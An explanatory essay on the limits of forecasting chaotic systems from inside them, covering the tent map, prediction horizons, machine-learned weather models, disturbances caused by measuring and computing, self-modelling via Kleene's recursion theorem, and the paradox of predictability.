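# Predicting a chaotic system from inside it

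## What does it take to predict a chaotic system?

A chaotic system follows deterministic laws but is hard to forecast because two nearly identical states soon diverge. A small error about the present therefore grows into a large error about the future. The weather is the usual example, and a pendulum hanging from another pendulum is a simpler one. Forecasting is even harder when the forecaster is part of the system, because measuring, computing and announcing the forecast are physical events that can change what happens next.

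The state of a system is the full set of numbers that describe it at one moment. A swinging pendulum's state, for example, consists of its angle and its speed. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, treated each state as a point in an abstract space with one dimension for each number. The path the state traces through this space over time is the system's trajectory. For the equations Lorenz studied, exactly one trajectory runs through each point. Such equations are deterministic, meaning that the complete state at one time fixes the state at every later time. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write this as U_t = f(U_0), where U_0 is the state of the whole universe at some starting time, U_t is its state at a later time, and f expresses the laws of nature.

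In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could make ideal use of such laws. It would know every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant (a modern reader would add the velocities), and it would be powerful enough to analyse all these data. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

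Much depends on whether this intellect is inside or outside the universe. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an external observer, who is outside the universe and whose forecasts have no effect on it, from an embedded observer, who is a physical part of it, such as a person or a very powerful computer. They hold that determinism makes the universe predictable in principle for an external observer but not for an embedded one.

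An embedded observer's forecast may also reach the system it is about. Suppose a computer predicts how someone will vote in a referendum and prints a 0 or a 1 on a slip of paper. The forecast is hidden if the slip stays in a locked drawer until the polls close, and revealed if the voter reads it before voting.

A forecaster inside the system faces three obstacles that people often confuse. Chaos amplifies any error in the forecaster's estimate of the present state. The forecaster's own activity disturbs the system. And revealing a forecast can make it false, as when a voter reads a prediction of their vote and votes the other way out of spite. Error growth affects any forecaster with imperfect instruments, inside or outside the system, and scientists have measured it more thoroughly than the other two obstacles.

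### The tent map and the prediction horizon

Lorenz's 1963 paper contains one of the simplest chaotic systems there is. Lorenz was solving three equations for a fluid heated from below, on a computer that needed about a second for each step. The solution circled one of two centres and switched between them at seemingly irregular intervals. But the highest value that one variable reached in each circuit appeared to fix the highest value in the next, and when Lorenz plotted each peak against its successor, the points fell on a curve shaped like a tent. Lorenz straightened the curve into a rule for a number x between 0 and 1:

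x becomes 2x if x is at most 1/2, and 2 − 2x otherwise.

This is the tent map. (Lorenz left the case x = 1/2 undefined; the usual version sends it to 1.) The rule stretches the interval to twice its length and folds the upper half back down. Stretching pulls neighbouring values apart, and folding keeps them between 0 and 1. Here is what happens to two starting values that differ by a thousandth:

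| Step | From 0.300 | From 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.736 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.528 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.144 |
| 9 | 0.400 | 0.112 | 0.288 |

The gap doubles at every step until step 7, when the two values lie on opposite sides of 1/2 and the fold starts to interfere with the doubling. By then, the sequence from 0.300 has settled into alternating between 0.4 and 0.8, but the gap between it and its neighbour has still grown. Lorenz showed that for every sequence, a small enough error ε grows to 2^k ε after k steps.

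The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate. If two states start a small distance δ₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly δ₀e^(λt), for as long as it stays small. For a rule with one variable, λ is the average of the natural logarithm of the absolute value of the rule's slope along a trajectory. The tent map's slope is 2 or −2 everywhere, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

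Now let Δ be the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast becomes useless at the time T when δ₀e^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose the forecaster knows x to within 10⁻⁶ and can tolerate an error of 0.1. The ratio Δ/δ₀ is 100,000, its natural logarithm is 11.5, and dividing by 0.69 gives 16.6, so the forecast fails at about step 17. An instrument a thousand times more precise extends the horizon by only ln(1000)/ln 2, or about 10 steps, and doubling the original horizon would take an instrument 100,000 times more precise. But each further thousandfold improvement adds the same 10 steps, so in the tent map the forecaster can reach any horizon with a precise enough instrument.

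In binary, each doubling moves the digits of x one place to the left and so uses up one digit of the initial measurement. Abbott, Calude and Svozil (2018), in *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics*, study a close relative of the tent map that deletes the first binary digit at every step. An observer can predict the leading digit after k steps with certainty if they can read more than k digits of the starting value, but not if they can read only k. The paper concludes that, at any finite time, whether a chaotic system is unpredictable depends on how precisely the observer can measure it. Heat and quantum uncertainty may ultimately limit that precision, though practical limits usually come first. The paper's definitions also assume that measurement does not alter the system and that the predictor does not interact with it, which an embedded observer cannot take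 for granted.

The computation needs those digits as much as the measurement does. If a computer stores x as a fraction with 50 binary digits, every tent-map sequence it computes reaches exactly 0 within 51 steps and stays there, while almost every true sequence wanders forever. Lorenz made the general point in 1963 that a machine with a fixed number of digits has only finitely many states, so any bounded solution it computes must eventually repeat.

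In most systems, unlike the tent map, the rate of error growth depends on the system's current state, and λ is only the average rate. Tim Palmer, a climate physicist, illustrates this with Lorenz's three fluid equations in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). From some starting points, a small ring of uncertainty does not grow for a while. From others, it soon spreads so far that nobody can tell which centre the system will circle next. Weather forecasters therefore run an ensemble, typically 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The less the forecasts spread apart, the more predictable the atmosphere is that day.

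### When better measurement stops paying

In 1969 Lorenz went further and proposed that some deterministic fluid systems have a prediction horizon that no reduction of the initial error can lengthen. In practice, an observer could not tell such a system from one governed partly by chance. People use "butterfly effect" for both this claim and the ordinary error growth in the 1963 equations, which has caused much confusion. Palmer uses "real butterfly effect" only for the 1969 claim.

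The argument depends on the atmosphere having motions of many sizes, and on errors growing faster in the smaller ones. Lorenz estimated that errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. So a forecaster who starts with the storm exactly right but the eddies wrong will soon get the clouds wrong, and then the storm. In Lorenz's simplified model, cloud-sized motions were predictable for about an hour, storm-sized motions for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

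Palmer turns this into a sum. Suppose that a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. Halve the width of the boxes. If errors in the newly included motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of the original seven days. The next halving adds a quarter. Repeating this without end gives

(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × 7 = 14 days.

In the tent map every halving of the initial error adds one more step, but here each halving adds half as much time as the last, so even infinitely many add only seven days to the original seven. The University of Oxford's explainer *Why do weather forecasts go wrong?* gives rough figures for real forecasts. Refining the resolution from 100 km to 50 km may gain a day, and from 50 km to 25 km half a day. The explainer also points out that the calculation assumes errors at the smallest scale everywhere in the world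 at once, rather than one butterfly causing one tornado.

Equations can be deterministic and still have a finite prediction horizon, according to Palmer, because the limit of zero error is singular, meaning that the horizon does not approach its zero-error value as the error shrinks. The horizon stays near 14 days however small the error is, but it is unlimited if the error is exactly zero. When Palmer wrote in 2024, no one had proved whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have this property.

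The horizon has a finite limit only if small motions carry enough of the energy. If energy falls off too steeply at smaller sizes, the added times don't shrink fast enough, and better measurement keeps extending the horizon. Palmer notes that the usual energy distribution of three-dimensional turbulence does give a finite limit. In real air, the series stops at around a millimetre, where viscosity smooths the flow. Measuring below that size presumably lengthens the horizon again, as in the tent map, but errors grow so fast there that the gain would be negligible.

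### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than Lorenz's 1969 argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Two weeks is just under three doublings, so the figure was originally an extrapolation from ordinary error growth. Later estimates are a little longer. Vonich and Hakim list about 15 days for the middle latitudes if forecasters could cut today's initial error tenfold; 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics, from finer models with nearly perfect starting data; and about 23 days for forecasts averaged over an ensemble. These studies did not all measure the same thing, and any horizon depends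 on how much error one is willing to tolerate.

The most direct test of a finite limit comes from Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, published in June 2026. They ran groups of five forecasts with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of the atmosphere. The differences between starting states ranged, from group to group, from today's typical uncertainty down to a thousandth of it. They defined a group's horizon as the time when the energy in the wind differences between its forecasts reached a quarter of the maximum. Down to about a tenth of today's uncertainty, the horizon lengthened as the logarithmic formula predicts. Below that, the gains shrank and the horizon levelled off, as Lorenz had proposed, at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure deserves little weight, because all the runs started from one date in June 2021 and Selz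 and Craig lacked the resources to include their most detailed version of ICON in this part of the work.

Machine-learned weather models, which are neural networks trained on some forty years of reconstructed past weather, behave differently. They now rival or beat conventional models on many measures of accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Selz and Craig ran six of them through the same test. Some, including Pangu-Weather and Aurora, showed no limit, and each cut in the initial error extended the forecast by the same amount of time, as in the tent map. GraphCast leveled off at 15 to 17 days because of numerical noise from the computation, not because of anything in the simulated weather. With two other networks, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the noise vanished when Selz and Craig switched from graphics processors to ordinary ones.

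*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four networks designed to produce ensembles and reaches a similar conclusion from less evidence. At a scale of about 400 km, three of the four started with as much spread as the conventional ensemble, a level that left no room for growth. Only NeuralGCM started with little enough spread to show rapid growth at that scale, but its spread did not grow rapidly.

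Either the networks lack something that the atmosphere has, or the atmosphere is more predictable than conventional models suggest. Vonich and Hakim lean towards the second view. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted GraphCast's starting state until its forecast matched the weather that had already occurred. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and no case failed. In 61 cases that they optimised over a longer period, the forecasts remained useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill up to 33 days. They infer that small-scale errors may have only a weak influence on large-scale weather.

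The tent map gives a reason for caution about this inference. If heads means "x is above 1/2" and tails means "x is below 1/2", some starting value will reproduce any list of fifty coin tosses, because fifty binary digits are enough to encode it. Finding that value afterwards is easy, but it doesn't make the coin predictable. GraphCast has far less freedom to fit. The inputs that Vonich and Hakim could adjust amount to about 1.6% of the numbers that the forecast had to match, and on average their corrections form a physically sensible pattern, a stronger circulation in the tropics. Their result is therefore more than a fit like the one to the coin tosses. But when they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so a good part of the adjustment was compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

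Prediction also requires precision. Once error growth is under way in GraphCast, the separation between nearby states doubles about once a day, and thirty doublings multiply an error by about a billion. Vonich and Hakim had to use higher-precision arithmetic for the longest runs because their adjustments to the starting state had become so fine. They have no method for finding such starting states before the weather has happened.

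Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer what looks like the right explanation of the networks' behaviour in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The training data leave out the small, fast motions, so the networks learn the average effect of those motions without learning how errors in them grow. To test this, they trained twelve networks of identical design on records of a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, varying how complete the records were. A network trained on only the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. One trained on the complete record showed very rapid error growth and forecast the slow variables about seven times worse. The Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about eight times smaller in the network trained on sparse data than in the true system, and in the horizon formula a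 smaller λ means a longer T.

They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that advance the weather by different intervals. The 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days, but small errors in the 1-hour version grew much more like those in ICON. All these networks are chaotic in the same sense as Lorenz's 1963 equations, because nearby states separate exponentially. However, most of them lack the extra-fast error growth that makes the forecast horizon finite.

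This weakens the case for a month of predictability, since a network whose training data left out the small motions provides little evidence about whether those motions limit forecasts of real weather. The evidence from conventional models is also limited. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that most of what is known about rapid error growth comes from numerical experiments with shortcomings of their own. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggested, partly from simulations of two winter storms, that errors at large scales may often spoil a forecast before errors from the smallest scales can spread to large ones. On present evidence, two to three weeks is a fair estimate of how far ahead day-to-day weather can be predicted. A strict limit is well supported in conventional models but unproved for the real atmosphere. Forecasters have not reached it. Selz and Craig estimate that it takes over only when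 initial errors fall to about a tenth of today's, so better observations can still extend forecasts.

### What stays predictable

Past the horizon, a forecaster can still predict frequencies and averages. In the tent map, for example, if x is uncertain by a millionth, stretching and folding spread that uncertainty over the whole interval after about 20 steps. But the forecaster can still predict that, for almost every starting value, x will fall between 0.2 and 0.3 on one step in ten in the long run.

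If we spread many points evenly between 0 and 1 and apply the rule once, the points that land between 0.2 and 0.3 come from two stretches, 0.1 to 0.15 and 0.85 to 0.9, which together hold a tenth of the points. Every other interval also receives a share of the points equal to its length, so an even spread stays even. Mathematicians call a system mixing if any small region of its states eventually spreads over all the accessible states in this way, after which the early details no longer affect the probabilities.

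Lorenz's 1963 paper opens with the same contrast in fluids, where the details of turbulence are irregular but its statistics are orderly. The University of Oxford explainer gives the example of planning a trip to a waterpark. Nobody can say months ahead whether the chosen day will be warm, but the number of warm days in a season is a matter of climate and much easier to predict. Ensemble forecasts fall between the two, giving the probability of a particular event. Palmer describes how relief agencies now use these probabilities to send food and medicine ahead of an extreme event, once its forecast chance passes a threshold they set beforehand.

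None of this limits an observer with perfect data, because if δ₀ is exactly zero, there is no error for chaos to enlarge. Lorenz concluded in 1963 that prediction of the sufficiently distant future is impossible "unless the present conditions are known exactly", and the 1969 limit also requires some initial error. Laplace's intellect has exact data by definition, so chaos is no objection to it. Rummens and Cuypers ask whether an embedded observer with infinitely precise measurements and unlimited computing power could forecast everything in its universe, though they accept that no finite machine could have either. They conclude that it could not, because the forecast is itself one of the events in that universe.

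## How much does a forecaster disturb what it forecasts, and can it correct for that?

Measuring, computing and announcing all disturb the world around the forecaster. These disturbances are often tiny, but chaos amplifies them just as it amplifies measurement errors. Even with perfect data, a forecaster inside the system would still go wrong if it left its own disturbances out of the calculation.

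### Measuring, computing and announcing

Measuring a system can disturb it. A thermometer slightly cools the tea it is dipped into, and the light used to see an object exerts pressure on it. Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, gives figures for Hyperion, a potato-shaped moon of Saturn. A photon of visible light carries only 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, while the moon's rotation has an energy of 2 × 10¹⁹ joules. But because Hyperion tumbles chaotically, a small difference in its rotation grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, roughly every 100 days. On Berry's figures, one photon changes the moon's spin by roughly one part in 10⁴⁶. If we ignore quantum effects, the horizon formula gives 100 days × ln(10⁴⁶), or about 29 years, before the photon makes a large difference to the tumbling.

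An astronomer who observes Hyperion through a telescope does not disturb it, because the sunlight would have struck the moon anyway. One who bounced a laser off Hyperion would disturb it by adding photons, which would spoil a forecast in the same way sunlight does.

Quantum mechanics limits how gently an observer can measure a system, whereas classical physics does not. Vastola (2020), in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, considers a version of Laplace's demon that lives inside the universe and has calculated the universe's future quantum state. To check the prediction, the demon must make a measurement, which alters the state and makes the prediction inaccurate.

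Computing disturbs the world through heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum cost. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The basic laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the lost difference has to go somewhere else, and it goes into the surroundings as heat. The least heat per erased bit is

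E = k_B T ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing about 140 bits releases as much energy as one of Berry's photons carries.

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. A computer that kept every intermediate result could in principle go below it, but its memory would fill up, so a forecaster with finite memory must eventually erase something. Real computers give off far more heat than the bound requires. A 100-watt processor gives off as much heat each second as the minimum for erasing 3 × 10²² bits.

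Announcing a forecast aloud also disturbs the air, even if nobody is listening. A person talking normally emits about a hundred-thousandth of a watt of sound, which in one second equals the minimum heat released by erasing a few thousand trillion bits. Usually, though, the announcement has a larger effect through the people who hear it and act on it.

### How small a push matters

In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel estimated how small a disturbance would spoil a forecast of the molecules in a gas. In the usual account, moving one gram of matter by one centimetre on the star Sirius is enough. Borel's book *Le Hasard* instead describes a tiny sphere beyond the edge of the visible universe. The physicist Léon Brillouin seems to have changed the example to a mass on a star in the 1960s.

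Shifting a gram of matter at Sirius, 8.6 light years away, changes its gravitational pull on every gas molecule here. This affects a collision only if that change differs between the two molecules about to collide, because an equal change everywhere would move the whole gas together. In the tenth of a billionth of a second between collisions, the difference moves one molecule relative to the other by about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ metres.

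Molecules are round, so one that strikes its neighbour slightly off the expected point bounces away at a slightly different angle. By the next collision, the error in its position has grown by a factor of roughly the distance travelled divided by the molecule's radius, which is about 300 in air. Forty collisions multiply the error by 300⁴⁰, or about 10⁹⁹, making it comparable to the size of a molecule. Molecules then start to miss neighbours they would have hit. The change in gravity takes 8.6 years to arrive, and the forecast fails about five billionths of a second later. Even if collisions amplified the error much less, the forecast would still fail within microseconds.

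Michael Berry, who wrote about Hyperion, had made a similar calculation in the 1970s. Gizmodo's *The Physical Limit of Trick Shots in Billiards* reports that he found uncertainty about a single electron makes a whole system of molecules unpredictable after about 60 collisions, and that he then considered billiard balls. In the best-known result for billiards, a forecast that ignores the gravity of a person standing beside the table fails by about the ninth collision.

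A rough calculation makes that figure plausible. A 70 kg person one metre away gives a ball an acceleration of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ metres per second squared. If the ball rolls 30 cm between collisions at one metre per second, the pull shifts it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres before the first collision, about the width of an atom. The 30 cm path is about ten times the ball's radius of just under 3 cm, so each collision multiplies the error by about ten, and after eight collisions it reaches 2 cm. The factor grows with the distance between collisions. PPPL's *Billiards*, a derivation on a Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory wiki, makes it proportional to the length of the table. The person beside the table could well be the forecaster, measuring the positions of the balls.

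Landauer's minimum looks large by comparison. The heat from one erased bit is nearly half the average energy of motion of an air molecule, so it can drastically change a molecule's path at once, rather than over forty collisions. A computer trying to predict the individual molecules around it would have to include every bit it erased. But the air's temperature and pressure are averages over enormous numbers of molecules, so rearranging the molecules doesn't change them.

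### From molecules to moving air

In still air, the disorder stays among the molecules. Turbulent air can carry it up to sizes that people care about.

The ordinary horizon formula is a poor guide to how this happens. According to Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, it holds only while the error in the air's velocity is smaller than the velocity of the smallest eddies. Larger errors grow at a rate that depends on their size δ, falling in proportion to 1/δ². Adding up the time that the error spends at each size gives a different horizon:

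T ≈ T₀ (Δ² − δ₀²) / U₀²

Here U₀ is the speed of the largest eddies, T₀ is the time they take to turn over, and δ₀ and Δ are again the initial and tolerable errors. If the forecaster can tolerate an error as large as U₀, an initial error of a tenth of U₀ gives a horizon of 0.99 T₀, and a hundredth of U₀ gives 0.9999 T₀. Making the initial error ten times smaller therefore lengthens the horizon by only about one per cent. These rapidly diminishing gains reflect Lorenz's 1969 limit.

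The random motion of molecules starts to matter at the scale of the smallest eddies, so even measuring those eddies exactly might not get a forecaster back to the region where the ordinary formula holds. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) asked whether this thermal noise alone could upset the largest eddies. They used figures typical of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. No computer can simulate the full equations of such a flow, so they used a shell model, which keeps a single velocity variable for each size of eddy, with each size half the one before. They then added random kicks of the strength that heat would produce, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ in the units of their equations.

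Runs that began in identical states but received different thermal kicks soon diverged. The formula that Bandak and colleagues fitted to the results implies that eddies 10 cm across become unpredictable in about two seconds, and eddies a kilometre across in about 17 minutes. At a scale of a few millimetres, the differences between runs were already 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the kicks could have caused there directly, so most of the difference must have come from smaller eddies. Lorenz described this spread from small motions to large ones in 1969. According to *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026), it takes only a few turnover times of the largest eddies, however small the eddies where it begins.

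Noise can be too weak to do this. *Beyond chaos* (2025), a review of the subject, notes that there should be a minimum level, which thermal noise does not obviously reach. Bandak and colleagues put the minimum at roughly e to the power −√Re, where Re, the Reynolds number, measures how far a fluid's motion outweighs the smoothing effect of its viscosity. For their layer of air, Re is about 2 × 10⁸, so the minimum has more than 6,500 zeros after the decimal point. The estimate is crude, but thermal noise exceeds it by an enormous margin, and so does the heat from erasing one bit.

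A weather forecaster therefore needs to worry about its own computer's heat only as it would about any other heater's. Valadão and colleagues followed a disturbance that began at a size below the smallest eddies. Viscosity damped it at first, and it started to grow only after about eight turnover times of those eddies. By then it could be too weak to distinguish from thermal noise. So a forecaster could account for all its own microscopic disturbances and gain nothing, because the molecules it has not tracked would spoil the forecast at about the same time. Even in a deterministic world, where those molecules do not move by chance, the forecaster doesn't know where they are.

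These results all come from shell models, which represent the sizes of a flow's motions but not their positions in space. Bandak and colleagues say they have not shown the same for the full equations of fluid motion.

### Putting the disturbance into the model

The tent map shows the forecaster's own effect on the system without these complications. Suppose the forecaster knows x exactly and computes without rounding, but forecasting adds 10⁻¹² to x. A forecast's coupling, ε, is the size of the change it makes to the system's state, so here ε = 10⁻¹².

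If the forecaster ignores the push, the error doubles at each step. It reaches a billionth after 10 steps, a millionth after 20, a thousandth after 30, and 0.069 after 36, then passes 0.1 at step 37. Pushing at every step instead of once is hardly worse. The error from the first push is always at least as large as the errors from all the later pushes combined, so the forecast fails at most one step sooner.

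A forecaster that knows how it will affect the system can include that effect in its model. Suppose that x is 0.300 and that printing the forecast will raise it to 0.301, the two starting values in the previous section's table. If the forecaster ignores the printer, it predicts 0.400 for step 9 instead of the correct value, 0.112, which it would get by starting the calculation from 0.301. A forecaster inside the system can therefore predict as well as an external observer if it knows its own effect exactly.

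An approximate correction helps much less than an exact one. If a forecaster knows its push of 10⁻¹² to within one per cent, the remaining error is 10⁻¹⁴, which reaches 0.1 at step 44 instead of step 37. To keep the error below 0.1 until step 100, it would have to know its push to about one part in 10¹⁹.

Past pushes cause no special difficulty, because the next measurement of x includes their effects. Weather services similarly update their models with new observations several times a day. Future pushes are harder to account for. They depend on how long the forecaster's calculation will run, how many bits it will erase and what it will print, so the forecaster needs a model of itself to predict them.

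### Can a forecaster contain a model of itself?

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing a reasoner that is part of its own environment, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She can't model it in every detail, because she would have to include a complete model of herself, which would have to be as big as she is.

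No part of a finite world can represent every possible state of the whole separately. A memory of n bits can be in at most 2ⁿ states. A world that contains this memory and anything else has more possible states than that, so the memory must represent at least two of them the same way.

Being smaller than its world does not by itself prevent a forecaster from modeling that world exactly. The forecaster needs a description of only the actual state, not every possible one, and a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. One sentence can describe a row of a billion identical tiles. In the online discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, a version of the same part of the survey, one reader doubted that an exact internal model is always impossible and asked what assumptions the claim rests on. Demski and Garrabrant themselves allow that an agent smaller than its world might know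 the true physics and the true starting conditions. Our own world, however, may not be simple enough to describe this way.

The philosopher Karl Popper raised a different objection in 1950, as part of an argument that even classical physics does not make everything predictable from within. A calculating machine that tries to describe its own present state changes its memory by writing the description, so the description is out of date once it is finished. Adding a description of that change alters the memory again, and so on without end. The machine is like Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who has spent a year writing about the first day of his life and falls further behind the longer he writes. Popper argued that a second machine could not solve the problem by supplying the description, because receiving it would also change the first machine.

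The endless series arises only if the description has to quote itself in full, and it doesn't. Consider this instruction:

Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with an exact copy of it. Its words appear twice, once as an order and once in quotation marks as the text the order works on. The quoted text doesn't describe the quotation marks around it, but following the order adds them. Programmers have used this method in most computer languages to write programs, called quines, that print their own complete text. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they both read as instructions and copy.

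The logician Stephen Kleene had proved the general result, his recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computable function f that takes a program's code and some other data y, there is a program e that, given y, produces f(e, y). So whatever a program can do with another program's code, some program can do with its own.

The proof is short. For any program x, let d(x) be the code of a program that takes y and runs x on the pair (x, y). Let p be a program that takes (x, y) and computes f(d(x), y), and let e be d(p). Given y, e runs p on (p, y), which yields f(d(p), y). This equals f(e, y) because e is d(p).

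So a forecaster can have a complete description of its own code and reason about it, despite the regress that Popper described. Demski and Garrabrant use this trick in an example where the programs for an agent and its universe refer to each other. The counting argument still holds, because the program represents only its actual code, not every state it might have been in.

### Having the code is not knowing the output

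Tristram Shandy's other problem, that the writing takes time, is much harder to get around. A program written to print the last digit of the trillionth prime number can print its own code almost at once. That code contains everything that determines the digit, but not the digit itself, which the program still has to compute.

A forecaster cannot learn what it will do by simulating its whole run step by step. Suppose the run takes T steps, including the simulation. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, so the simulation takes at least T steps, and the forecaster needs at least one more to use the result. T would then have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for a finite number, so the forecaster never finishes. A faster computer doesn't help, because the run being simulated speeds up by the same amount.

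Demski and Garrabrant point out that two forecasters fall into the same loop if they predict each other by running each other's code. They describe one theoretical escape, called a reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the device itself. It answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. But forecasters that use it need unlimited processing power, so it can't help a real machine.

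A shortcut sometimes exists. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes a million steps, while anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 gets 500,000,500,000 immediately. However, a shortcut isn't guaranteed. Computer scientists have proved that some problems can be solved in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but not in about n². A forecast of the whole world is unlikely to have a shortcut. Vastola writes that a prediction is worthless if it takes longer than waiting for the event, and cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that simulating the universe since the big bang would take about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10¹²⁰ bits.

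Demski and Garrabrant call this condition logical uncertainty. A reasoner may know exactly which world it is in and still be unsure of most of what follows from that. It can still assign sensible probabilities. Before the prime-number program finishes, for example, a sensible observer would give each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 a probability of about a quarter, since no large prime ends in anything else. Garrabrant and others have worked out a method, logical induction, for assigning reasonable probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. A forecaster can apply it to its own calculations, but the probabilities it gets are far from enough for a correction to one part in 10¹⁹.

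Ganguly (2025) goes further in *Dual Computational Horizons* and argues that an agent cannot, in general, compute its own prediction horizon. The argument is a short sketch with gaps. At most it shows that no single method works for every environment. In particular environments the calculation can be trivial, as in the tent map, where it takes one logarithm.

### What a forecaster can correct

Most forecasters don't need a detailed model of themselves. For example, a computer that predicts tomorrow's temperature in its own room and draws a steady 100 watts can represent itself as a 100-watt heater, leaving out its code, its memory and the contents of its computations. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a reasoner smaller than its world has to use high-level models anyway, which describe tables and chairs instead of atoms, and the reasoner can appear in such a model as one more object. The heater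 model works because the room's temperature depends on the total heat and hardly at all on which bits the computer erases or when.

The forecaster can also make its own disturbance easier to predict. It can decide beforehand to compute for exactly an hour, idling if it finishes early, to draw the same power throughout, and to print its answer on a card of fixed weight. Its disturbance is then nearly the same whatever answer it reaches, and a trial run can measure it. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to simulate its own calculation to know how much it will disturb the system. Cryptographers already use a similar method when they write programs whose running time doesn't depend on secret data, so that an attacker can't learn the key by timing them.

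A forecaster still needs precision, because a trial run measures its push on the system only as accurately as the instruments allow. In the tent map, knowing that push ten times more precisely extends the forecast by about three steps, the same gain as measuring x ten times more precisely. In a chaotic system, then, a forecaster can correct for a steady, well-measured push only up to some horizon. It can't correct for the exact path its waste heat takes through the surrounding molecules. Nor can it correct for the random part of a quantum measurement, because on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics no earlier fact determines that part.

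Fixing the card's weight does not help if the push depends on which digit is printed on it. Printing a 1 may take less ink than printing a 0, and a person who reads the card may care a great deal which digit it is. Even so, the forecaster can often manage without simulating itself. It can work out what would happen if it printed each digit, then print one that would come true. With two possible forecasts, this takes only two calculations. But if the reader is a voter determined to do the opposite of the forecast, neither digit would come true.

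## Can a device be built to falsify any forecast it is told?

Yes, and the device can be simple. Imagine a box with a red and a green light on top and a red and a green button in front. Pressing a button forecasts that the light of the same color will come on, but the wires are crossed, so the green button turns on the red light and the red button turns on the green one. Philosophers call this a counterpredictive device, meaning a mechanism that takes in a forecast of its own action and does the opposite. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) describes a program of about ten lines that asks the user whether it will choose "true" or "false", reads the reply and chooses the other.

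*One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2025) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Holton that places Laplace's intellect inside the universe, with the box in front of it. A superintelligent machine must press a button at 11:59 to forecast which light will be on at noon. The machine knows the laws and the complete state of a deterministic world, so its forecast should be right. But the box is built to falsify any forecast it is told, so if it is working, the forecast should be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

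### The argument in four lines

Rummens and Cuypers reduce the paradox to simple algebra. At time t₀, someone asks the forecaster what the box will do at a later time t₂. The box's action, A, is 0 for red and 1 for green. At a time t₁ between t₀ and t₂, the forecaster must print its forecast as a digit, P, which is either 0 or 1.

1. The task: the forecast succeeds only if P = A.
2. Revelation: P reaches the box before t₂.
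3. Counterprediction: if P reaches the box, then A = not-P.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give A = not-P, and putting this into line 1 gives P = not-P.

Neither digit solves the last equation, so even perfect data and unlimited computing power don't help. This makes Rummens and Cuypers's argument stronger than the usual ones about limited forecasters, which show that for a particular machine there is some event it can't predict. In their example, no forecaster can correctly predict one specific event if it has to announce its forecast to the box.

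The box's action is still determined. To show this, Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the forecaster prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. It finds none, so it prints 0 at t₁, and the box does 1 at t₂. Both events follow from the initial state and the laws, so anyone who knows the arrangement can work them out in advance. The forecaster can also work out that the box will do 1, but it can't print 1, because then the box would do 0.

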